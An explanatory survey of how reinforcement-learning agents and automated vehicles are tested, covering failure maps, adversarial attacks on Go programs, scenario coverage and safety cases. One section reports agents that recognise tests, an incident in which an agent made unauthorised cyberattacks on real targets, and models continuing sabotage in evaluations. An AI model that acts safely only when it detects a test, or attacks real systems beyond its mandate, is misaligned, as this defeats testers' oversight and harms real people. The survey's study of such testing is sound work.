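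A suspicion, based on the task, about where agents will fail is especially useful if it still holds after retraining. Lin and colleagues checked this by mapping the failures of nine agents, three for each of the first three tasks, trained with eight different algorithms in all. They ran up to 100,000 tests per task. Agents trained with different algorithms had *block-shaped* failures, solid clusters of starting states from which the agent failed, in the parts of the task expected to be hard. They also had *point-shaped* failures, which were scattered and did not match the suspicion.

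Some of the failing points may be small blocks. Cart Pole has four starting variables, so 100,000 evenly spread tests give only about 18 values per variable. A block narrower than an eighteenth of each range could easily appear as a single failing test. With a coarse grid, it hardly matters whether a failure region is a point or a small block, because one test in a cell will probably miss either.

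The suspicions were also imprecise. Lin and colleagues suspected both sides of the map in Cart Pole and all four corners in Lunar Lander, but the Cart Pole agent from the comparison failed mainly on the left side, and the Lunar Lander agent in one corner. In Mountain Car they suspected starts at rest near position −0.5, but the failures were concentrated near −0.3, a fifth of the position range away. PRT still needed far fewer tests than random testing, but MDPFuzz, the reward-guided fuzzer, needed only 96 because low rewards around the failure region led its search there. That figure seems to leave out 2,000 random passing runs that MDPFuzz received beforehand, since its average time of 4.7 seconds is too short to include them. A tester would expect to find about one failure while collecting those runs.

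Testing in the wrong places can make an agent look safer than it is. G-Model, which generates unusual tests, concentrated on the edges of the ranges, partly because Lin and colleagues had to move its invalid tests there. In each of 19 out of 20 Mountain Car experiments, it ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure. Someone who mistook one experiment's tests for random ones would calculate a 95% upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate. The measured rate was 0.056%, almost 19 times that bound.

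### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Even when starts can be ranked by difficulty, it is unsafe to test only the hardest one in each cell and assume that the agent can handle the rest. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) shows why by looking for pairs of tests in which an agent passes one and fails an easier version of it.

One of their agents drives on a two-lane highway. Removing a car ahead of it makes the task easier, because any sequence of driving decisions that avoids a crash with the car there also avoids one without it. If the agent avoids a crash with the extra car but crashes without it, the crash must have been avoidable. They also made Lunar Lander easier by lowering the ground, which gives the spacecraft more time, and a walking task easier by smoothing the terrain.

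The highway task is simple enough that one can calculate which crashes a perfect driver could have avoided. With the randomness fixed, the agent had about 80 avoidable failures in an average experiment. Eniser and colleagues tried up to 500 harder versions of each failing state. For 71 of the failures, or nearly nine in ten, they found a version that the agent passed. A partition by number of cars would therefore not separate the passes from the failures. The result doesn't show that the agent drove better in heavy traffic, because a single pass in up to 500 attempts was enough to count.

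*Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing RL agents, reports more than 100 similar failures in Cart Pole, using a smaller pole angle as the easier case. These are less convincing because a smaller angle isn't always easier. If a pole leans to the right and is swinging back to the left, starting it closer to upright can make it overshoot further. Difficulty depends on combinations of variables, so a tester who ranks each variable separately can get the order wrong.

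Some failures on a map may also be unavoidable, so they aren't evidence of a flaw in the agent. This was true of at least half of the failures in Eniser and colleagues' Lunar Lander tests. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the hardest starting states in their tasks could be solved.

### Learning where rare failures lie

A tester who doesn't have a good idea of where an agent fails can try to learn this from data. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did so in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* for two simulated tasks, a humanoid that has to stay standing and a car on a race track. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test as long as its training would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failure.

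Such an agent fails too rarely for a network to learn from those failures which starting states are risky. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. The network predicts the probability of failure from each starting state. Their search draws a batch of random starting states, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

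| Task | Random testing, median episodes to a failure | Learned search | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, using the predictor cut the average time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. All starting states came from the task's normal distribution, so the search made the agent fall without using unrealistic situations.

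About one in 33 of the starting states chosen for the humanoid led to a fall, so the failures were highly concentrated. But a neural network identified the region where they occurred, and Uesato and colleagues didn't test whether a simple grid could have isolated it. There is little reason to expect that it could, because dozens of joint positions matter in combination.

The method works only if the final agent fails in similar ways to its weaker versions. A simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those conditions but still failed on others.

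A learned suspicion can also help estimate the failure rate in use. If the tester draws start $x_i$ with probability density $q(x_i)$ instead of its density in use, $p(x_i)$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. A failure from a start that the tester draws 100 times too often therefore counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the tester has some chance of drawing every start that can fail. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 humanoid episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

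If the predictor wrongly rates a group of dangerous starting states as safe, the tester will rarely sample them, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Finding a few failures among them would raise the estimate sharply. The weighting corrects for unequal sampling, but it can't account for failures that the tests never reach.

### Go programs and opponents that search for weaknesses

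In the board game Go, an agent can perform extremely well and still have a weakness that an opponent can reach almost at will. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. The strongest open-source program, KataGo, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an *adversary*, a program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Its most successful strategy is the *cyclic attack*, in which KataGo ends up with a ring-shaped group of stones and does not detect the threat to the group until it is too late. The original adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. A later adversary could win even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the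 attack and used it without a computer's help.

According to FAR.AI's page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. This shared weakness suggests a common cause in how the programs learn. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ruled out the type of neural network as the cause by training a program with a transformer instead, which still lost to cyclic attacks. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions these attacks create.

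They also tested two ways of training the weakness out. KataGo's developer had added hand-written cyclic positions to a small share of its practice games, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained a program to beat the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary to beat the program. Newly trained adversaries defeated both programs:

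| Defended program | Type of attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |

The adversaries used much less computing power than the programs they beat, and the separately trained one used less than 5% as much as the defended program. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack doesn't involve rings, so repairing one weakness had not removed the others.

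The nine rounds show that even a cell designed around a known failure can be far from homogeneous. A tester who knew about the cyclic attack could create a cell for positions with a ring-shaped group. The final program beat all eight earlier adversaries in that cell and lost only a few percent of those games, so the cell would have looked nearly safe. The next adversary used a slightly different ring, with a smaller group of its own stones inside, and won often, although human players find these variants about equally easy to defend against.

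A later design, *ResTNet* (2024), combines transformer layers with the kind of network KataGo usually uses. It significantly reduced an existing cyclic adversary's success rate from an average of 70.44%. But KataGo's own defence had also stopped an existing adversary, then failed against new ones. As of December 2026, no published work appears to show a Go program withstanding newly trained adversaries.

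These positions are rare in games against ordinary opponents, and KataGo's failure rate in those games may be very low, but an opponent who knows the attack can steer almost every game towards them. This changes the operational profile so much that a failure rate measured in ordinary games can't be used to bound how often KataGo would lose to such an opponent.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these searches assume that an agent would behave the same way if the same situation arose in use. A Cart Pole agent receives only four numbers, so it cannot tell a test from real use. An agent built on a language model reads instructions, file names and web pages, any of which may reveal that it is in a test. Its belief about whether it is being tested can affect its actions, but ordinary descriptions of a scenario leave that belief out.

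Suppose an agent fails in 5% of real runs in some cell, but never fails when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.5%, and it has a 61% chance of passing 100 tests without a failure. The tester would then calculate an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, which is below the true 5%. If the agent recognises every test, more testing of the same kind will never reveal the problem.

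In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes how some of the agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during the tests. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why the model pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on). The reason matters for predicting behaviour outside the test. An agent that believed its targets were fictional might hold back in real use, but in the test it could behave exactly like an agent that would attack real targets too. If a later model attacked less often in the same test, the drop could reflect better behaviour, recognition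 of the test, or both.

AISI had faced a similar uncertainty in April, when it tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised treating the results with caution, because models increasingly recognise evaluations and its tests covered only a limited range of misaligned behaviour.

An agent can also be misinformed about whether it is in a test. Anthropic examined four other incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may take actions it would avoid in real use, so recognising a test could also make it behave worse. A tester therefore can't just add a safety margin on the assumption that the agent will behave worse in real use than in tests.

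Testers can measure whether an agent recognises a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, check whether models can distinguish test runs from real deployment, and name both recognition and limited scenario coverage as weaknesses of their evaluation. Comparing failure rates in more and less realistic versions of the same scenario could show whether realism matters. But splitting each cell into "recognised" and "not recognised" is difficult, because an agent may recognise a test without saying so.

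### Evidence about larger agents

The clearest failure maps come from tasks with only two or four starting variables. Lin and colleagues could not map the humanoid's failures this way because it has 47. Instead, they looked at all 1,081 pairs of variables and plotted the pair in which the failures were most tightly clustered. With so many pairs, some would show clusters by chance, so this plot is weak evidence that the humanoid's failures form blocks. PRT's advantage over random testing was also smaller for the humanoid (2.4 times) than for Cart Pole (nearly 8 times).

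Lin and colleagues trained each agent until it failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random starts. Their comparison therefore can't show whether suspicion would work as well for an agent that fails once in a million episodes. Further training might remove the large blocks of failing states first and leave only scattered points, or it might shrink the blocks without moving them.

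Larger tasks may give an adversary more to exploit. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies adversaries that block some of the actions available to agents trained by self-play. In a version of the small poker game Leduc with 50 states, a targeted adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random blocking. In a version with 5,531 states, it did 4.8 times as much. However, these figures only compare games of different sizes, and even the largest has far fewer states than Go.

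The Go results prove that an agent can perform excellently on average and still have weaknesses that are easy to find. They don't show how common such weaknesses are in large agents trained for other tasks. Mapping failures from randomly sampled starts won't settle that question for very reliable agents. If an agent fails once in a million episodes, a map with four million starts, as many as Mazouni and Gotlieb used, would contain about four failures, too few to tell whether failures are clustered or scattered.

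## Field data on how completely driving scenarios are catalogued

Unlike a simulator, a public road has no built-in limit on the situations an agent can encounter, so testers first have to compile a list of situations and then find out what it leaves out. Developers of automated vehicles have the most practice at this. Most of their systems are not pure RL agents and typically combine hand-written software with learned components. But the list describes the traffic, regardless of the software driving the vehicle, so the same gaps would affect an RL agent on the same roads. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) already suggests using one of the coverage measures below to check the training data of a learned route planner.

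Developers test by scenario because random driving takes too long. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) cite a figure of 6.61 billion test kilometres, calculated from fatal accidents on German motorways.

### From the design domain to a single test

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system's developers intend it to work. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), it covers road types, traffic, weather, light and geography, and testers use it to discard irrelevant scenarios. The scenarios that remain still don't form a finite list, and as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation.

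Testers group situations into *scenario categories*, such as "another car cuts in ahead". Each category has parameters, such as the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, and each parameter has a range. Choosing one value for every parameter gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

Hauer and colleagues treat the categories as the cells of a partition, but in practice the categories often overlap, because a car can follow one vehicle while being overtaken by another.

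A recorded scenario may not test the same thing in every system. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes into a gap between two others and gets too close to one of them. Given the same scenario, a more cautious version of the software stays in its lane, so the run no longer tests a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new tests.

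### Three kinds of gap

A catalogue can lack a whole category, or it can include the category but lack part of a parameter's range, such as cut-ins at very short distances. The recordings it was built from can also omit something that happened on the road, such as a vehicle that the sensors missed.

Researchers use "complete" in more than one sense. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, call a set of categories complete if it adequately captures all the driving situations relevant to a stated use. They treat completeness as a yes-or-no property and coverage as a percentage. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, use "completeness" for data with no missing values, so a database could be complete in one sense and not in the other.

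### Measuring coverage on German motorways

De Gelder and colleagues propose four measures. The first asks whether the recorded scenarios cover the design domain. Testers attach tags to each scenario, such as "truck" or "vehicle ahead in the left lane". If $G$ is the set of tags, $S$ the set of categories and $N(g,s)$ the number of scenarios in category $s$ with tag $g$, then

$$C_{\text{tag}}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|G|\,|S|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{s\in S}\min\big(n,N(g,s)\big).$$

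A score of 100% means that every combination of a tag and a category occurs at least $n$ times.

The other three measures ask whether the categories account for everything in the recordings. If $T$ is the set of recorded moments and $M(t)$ the number of scenarios under way at moment $t$, the time-based measure is

$$C_{\text{time}}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\min\big(n,M(t)\big).$$

With $n=1$, this is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. The actor-based measure is the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. The fourth measure also checks whether they play that part at the times when they are relevant:

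$$C_{\text{actor, time}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{|T_a|}\sum_{t\in T_a}\min\big(1,K(a,t)\big),$$

where $A$ is the set of relevant road users, $T_a$ the moments at which road user $a$ is relevant, and $K(a,t)$ the number of scenarios that involve $a$ at moment $t$.

They applied the measures to highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the vehicle under study and found about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags, tag coverage was 100% for $n=10$. Based on the published counts, it is 96.6% for $n=100$, and almost all of the shortfall comes from the two categories in which the vehicle under study changes lanes.

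This result depends on the choice of tags. All 18 describe the types, positions and movements of nearby vehicles, and none describes weather, light or the road. If the tester added a tag for rain and none of the recordings showed rain, coverage would fall only to 94.7%.

The ten categories covered about 75% of the driving time. In the remaining quarter, either there was no other vehicle or none fitted any of the categories. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" raises coverage to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also reach 100%. Software that wrongly detects scenarios can raise coverage too.

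Broad categories can't raise actor coverage so easily, because each road user has to play a main part in one of them. Actor coverage was 100% for vehicles in the same lane within 10 metres ahead, but lower at 15 metres. In a traffic jam, the second car ahead can be within 15 metres, and it has no part in any of the categories. Including vehicles in other lanes or behind lowered coverage substantially.

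The measures also conflict, because adding rare categories helps account for everything in the recordings but makes it harder to find every tag in every category. None of the four measures involves a test result. The recordings show ordinary traffic, so even 100% on all four would mean only that testers have material for building tests.

### Four intersections without a gap

Glasmacher and colleagues test the claim that their catalogue of driving scenarios is complete by breaking it into smaller claims, stating the opposite of each, and looking for evidence that the opposite is true. If recorded traffic contains a moment that fits no category, the catalogue is incomplete.

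One study tested its scenario categories on inD, a set of drone recordings from four urban intersections in Germany. The 13,499 recorded paths contained 59,253 basic scenarios, each involving the vehicle under study and one other road user. Every second of the recordings fitted at least one category. Each category had to be defined by what it includes, because a catch-all such as "anything that isn't a vehicle" would accept things that nobody had thought about. The result is therefore stronger evidence of completeness than full coverage reached with a catch-all.

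The number of scenarios makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all come from four intersections. If those four were a random sample, finding no gap at any of them would show only, with 95% confidence, that no more than 53% of all intersections have one. Glasmacher and colleagues say that the data are far from complete for a reasonable design domain. They also assume a system that reacts only to the movements of other road users, and leave out perception problems such as glare.

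A catalogue can also go out of date when new kinds of road user appear, so they recommend checking it regularly. Combining databases can widen the evidence. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the European project SUNRISE, which lets users search several scenario databases as if they were one.

### Ranges within a category

Once a category is on the list, the tester can divide its parameters into bins and count the bins with a test. Weighting each bin by how often it occurs gives

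$$C_{\text{weighted}}=\sum_{b\ \text{tested}}P(b),$$

where $P(b)$ is the probability that a scenario of this category falls in bin $b$. This is more useful than a plain count for estimating failures in use, because $1-C_{\text{weighted}}$ is the share of these scenarios for which the tester has no evidence.

Weighting bins by how often they occur can also hide the fact that the most dangerous bin wasn't tested. Suppose a tester divides cut-ins into ten bins by gap length, and the bin with the shortest gaps contains 0.5% of cut-ins. Testing only the other nine gives a plain coverage of 90% and a weighted coverage of 99.5%. A vehicle that crashes at every gap in the untested bin would still crash in one cut-in out of 200.

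The probabilities of extreme scenarios matter most and are the hardest to estimate. De Gelder and colleagues found 2,992 cut-ins on the motorways, so a bin with the most extreme 0.5% of gaps would contain about 15. If an equally rare extreme of relative speed were independent of the gap, the expected number of cut-ins with both extremes would be 0.07.

Simulated traffic can leave out values that are much more common. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes from CARLA, the simulator used in several of the RL experiments above. It represented each scene as a network of road users linked by relations such as "follows" or "drives alongside", then searched the networks for 18 typical patterns, which accounted for 62% of the road users.

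| Pattern | Share of real scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle follows another, no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection, three vehicles | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

Even when a pattern occurred in both real and simulated traffic, the speeds could differ. In scenes with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, the vehicle alongside often drove at 12 to 15 metres per second (43 to 54 kilometres per hour) in real traffic but rarely did in simulation. An agent could pass in every situation this simulated traffic produced while hardly ever encountering an ordinary city manoeuvre. Mühlenstädt and Bause generated the traffic with their own script, so another script might leave different gaps.

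Developers can fill gaps with artificial scenes, but only gaps that somebody has noticed. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows one such scene, which the robotics company Nuro generated from a written description.

### How soon new categories stop appearing

As recordings accumulate, new categories should appear less often. In the intersection data of Glasmacher and colleagues, the number of distinct basic scenarios clearly levelled off, as did the range of starting speeds. The amount of data needed varied by parameter.

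Hauer and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop collecting. They compare the problem to collecting football stickers, where the last few take the longest to find. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into categories and work out how often each one occurs.
2. Add an imaginary undiscovered category with a chosen probability, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Simulate random draws to find how many are needed to see every category at least once, with 95% probability.
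4. Stop collecting if the real data already contain more scenarios than that and no new category has turned up.

They tried the rule on four sets of categories, three of them invented. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied it to the German motorway recordings. They used a neural network to sort the scenarios three times, into 64, 128 and 253 categories. The table shows how many scenarios the rule requires for three probabilities of the imaginary category.

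| Categories | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 (invented) | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, 45 (invented) | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 (from US driving data) | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 (invented) | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| German motorways, 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| German motorways, 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
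| German motorways, 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of these numbers are close to 3 divided by the probability of the imaginary category, the same formula as the 95% bound for passed tests. The simulation adds little to this formula when the imaginary category is much rarer than all the others. When some known categories are just as rare, the required number is higher, as in the invented city with 30.

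Roßberg and colleagues conclude that finer categories need more data. They trained the network on 9,841 scenarios. With 64 categories, that is enough for a hypothetical category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, but with 128 it is only a third of what the rule requires. Whether the same recordings satisfy the rule therefore depends on the number of categories, and they found no reliable way to choose that number.

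Categories with a single recording probably explain the jump. If a category contains only one of $n$ recordings, its estimated probability is $1/n$, and it takes about $3n$ draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. For 9,841 recordings that is about 29,500 draws, close to the 29,986 in the table. A catalogue with even one such category would always seem to need about three times as much data as the tester has.

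The experiment is weak evidence about real motorways for two reasons. The researchers balanced the data so that lane changes were about as common as staying in lane, so the frequencies don't match those of ordinary traffic. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest category, however poorly it fits, so the tester would never see a new category appear.

A tester can get a more useful result by fixing the catalogue first and then checking new recordings against it. The rule of Hauer and colleagues limits only the probability of a single missing category, while this check limits the probability of all unlisted situations combined. If 50,000 independent new scenarios all fit the catalogue, unlisted situations make up less than 0.006% of traffic, with 95% confidence. At that limit, a fleet that meets a million scenarios a day could still meet 60 unlisted ones.

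Both calculations require independent samples from the traffic the vehicle will meet. Successive scenarios from one drive are not independent, because they share a road, weather and time of day. Hauer and colleagues add that people who collect data only in flat country are unlikely to discover what happens in the mountains.

### Many kinds of rare event

New categories can also keep appearing for longer than anyone can drive. In the slides *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The second pattern is called a *heavy tail*.

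If developers perfectly repair every kind of surprise they see, the expected results are as follows:

| Test miles | 100 kinds: number seen | Miles per surprise after repair | 100,000 kinds: number seen | Miles per surprise after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 63 | 2.7 million | 100 | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | 100 | 22 billion | 995 | 1.01 million |
| 10 billion | 100 | practically none left | 9,516 | 1.11 million |

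After a billion miles, the developers in the second world have fixed ten times as many kinds of surprise as those in the first, but the vehicle is only 1% safer.

Developers can tell which world they are in by checking how often each kind of surprise recurs. After a billion miles, each fleet has recorded about 1,000 surprises. Each kind has occurred about ten times in the first world, while nearly every surprise in the second is the first of its kind. In the second world, the unseen-species estimate described earlier would correctly predict that about 99% of future surprises will also be of new kinds.

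Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and the slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives a reason to expect a heavy tail, which is that ordinary things can combine in very many ways. If a pedestrian has a hand on the post of a fixed stop sign, the car must stop and may then drive on. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. A catalogue with "pedestrian", "pole" and "stop sign" as separate tags would count all three as covered in both cases.

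The essay also counts any mistake without an equipment fault as an "edge case", meaning something that appeared too rarely in the system's training. Under this definition, failures in common situations count too, so a high number of edge cases can't show that the world has a heavy tail. Koopman's example is Waymo's robotaxis, which had trouble stopping for school buses. A school district tried to help train them to stop, but failed. A stopped school bus is an obvious category to list, so a longer catalogue would not have solved this problem.

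### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed a commissioned report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a California regulator. That report deals mainly with what the company told officials, and relies on the engineering firm Exponent for the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two firms' findings into a timeline:

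| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead of the robotaxi |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths suggest that a Nissan in the next lane may hit her |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
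| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Koopman's account of the two firms' findings does not include Cruise's list of test scenarios, so any match between the events and gaps in a catalogue is an inference. The evidence for a missing category is strongest for the moments before the impact. The software predicted the paths of both the Nissan and the pedestrian but did not consider that they might collide. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event an "insane hypothetical". Catalogues built from pairs, like the basic scenarios of Glasmacher and colleagues, also omit collisions between two other road users, because each scenario includes only the vehicle under study and one other road user.

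Exponent concluded that the Cruise robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. But Koopman quotes Exponent as also saying that failing to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the lane contributed to the accident. Both findings can be true if nobody could have foreseen the exact collision but a careful driver would have slowed down for a pedestrian stranded in the next lane.

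Any catalogue of city driving scenarios would include a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. Here the distance was short and she arrived from an unusual direction, so a missed parameter range may have contributed. But Exponent found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the impact. The robotaxi responded late, taking about half a second to send the braking command, and it had classified and tracked her only intermittently since the first collision. The situation was also a familiar one a few seconds earlier, when the robotaxi predicted that she would be out of its lane in time and sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing it.

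The dragging had a different cause. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, which led the robotaxi to pull over, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The pedestrian's legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software never recognised that someone was underneath. The robotaxi stopped early only because a wheel was slipping. It would have passed a test of a side collision followed by a correct pullover, and might have passed a test of a frontal collision that its sensors recognised. Both categories would then have counted as covered, although the software could still misclassify one as the other.

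## Coverage as evidence in a safety case

Before a driverless vehicle may carry passengers, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Developers increasingly present that evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many safety cases include a coverage figure, and how strongly it supports the claim of safety depends on the rest of the argument.

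### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this truck can park itself in this yard with acceptable risk", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, proposes that the evidence describe the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the tests, and the way the company manages safety. The safety case should also explain why the evidence is complete enough to support the claims, so that a regulator doesn't have to guess why the test results are sufficient.

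In *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025) worked through the example of a truck reversing its trailer into a loading dock. Two of their safety goals were that the truck must not collide and must not operate unless the required conditions hold. They turned these goals into three measurable indicators, one of which was docking precision. Their method sets the required coverage and the stopping rule before anyone selects scenarios. They then tested in simulation, with a scale model and with a full-size truck. The safety case includes the test results and the coverage, along with its assumptions and limitations. They add that judging whether a set of tests covers enough is still difficult.

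Reviewers look for *defeaters*, claims that would invalidate a step of the argument if true. Glasmacher and colleagues looked for defeaters by searching for traffic that fitted none of their categories.

### Seven steps from coverage to acceptable risk

A typical argument from coverage has six premises and a conclusion. If any premise fails, the conclusion loses its support.

| Step | Evidence that could support it | What would defeat it |
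|---|---|---|
| 1. The cells include every relevant situation | A systematic analysis of the design domain, and new recordings that all fit the cells | A real situation that fits no cell |
| 2. The tester has run a test in every cell | Logs that link each run to one cell | Cells that the agent merely passed through during a run |
| 3. The agent passed the tests | Verdicts from an oracle that checks the whole run | A dangerous run that the oracle accepted, or repeated attempts until the agent passed |
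| 4. The tests stand for the rest of each cell | A proof for the whole cell, or many random tests in it | A failure in a cell where the agent had passed |
| 5. The simulator matches the world | Measurements of the same manoeuvres on a test track | A condition that the simulator leaves out |
| 6. The agent in use behaves like the one in the tests | A software identifier and a record of every change | Retraining, new sensors, or an agent that recognises tests |
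| 7. The risk is therefore acceptable | A failure rate, weighted by use and severity, that is below a stated limit | Failures that are rare but severe enough to exceed the limit |

It is especially hard to show that the cells include every relevant situation. In *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024) offer three arguments from a German research project on urban driving: a method for describing every element of the design domain, a formal proof that the method can produce a sufficiently complete model, and a check during validation that no new scenario turns up. The method and the proof start from a description of the domain, so they are unlikely to reveal anything that everyone forgot to describe. The check can, but only if the testers look at enough independent traffic.

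A developer can also leave situations out for a good reason. Glasmacher and colleagues point out that radar can't detect colour, so a catalogue for a radar-only function can ignore the colours of other vehicles. The safety case should record that reason, because it stops being valid if someone adds a camera.

Narrowing the design domain also shortens the list. However, *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* explains that the safety case must then show that the system will not leave its domain. For example, if the developers of a shuttle exclude rain, they can delete the cells for driving in rain, but they need to add cells for rain that begins during a trip.

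It is easy to overestimate how closely a simulator matches the world. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, note that estimating collisions in simulation takes a fraction of the time and effort of road testing, but that the estimates are valid only if the scenarios and the models of sensor limitations are accurate and sufficiently complete.

Checking a simulator by repeating real episodes in it and comparing the verdicts can take as many real episodes as testing the agent directly. Suppose 3,000 random real episodes all end safely, as the simulator predicted. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the simulator misses a real failure in at most 0.1% of episodes. But those 3,000 episodes would support the same 0.1% limit on the agent's failure rate without any simulator.

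Comparing measurements is more useful. If the simulated truck always stops within 20 centimetres of where the real one does, the tester can treat every simulated run in which the truck comes within 20 centimetres of an obstacle as a failure. This still assumes that the error stays within 20 centimetres in situations nobody measured, and the safety case should include that assumption.

### Standards for scenarios and learned components

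The standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a working camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. It divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Testing a catalogue of scenarios helps developers find and reduce the known hazards. A coverage percentage can't measure the unknown ones, because its denominator contains only scenarios that somebody has listed.

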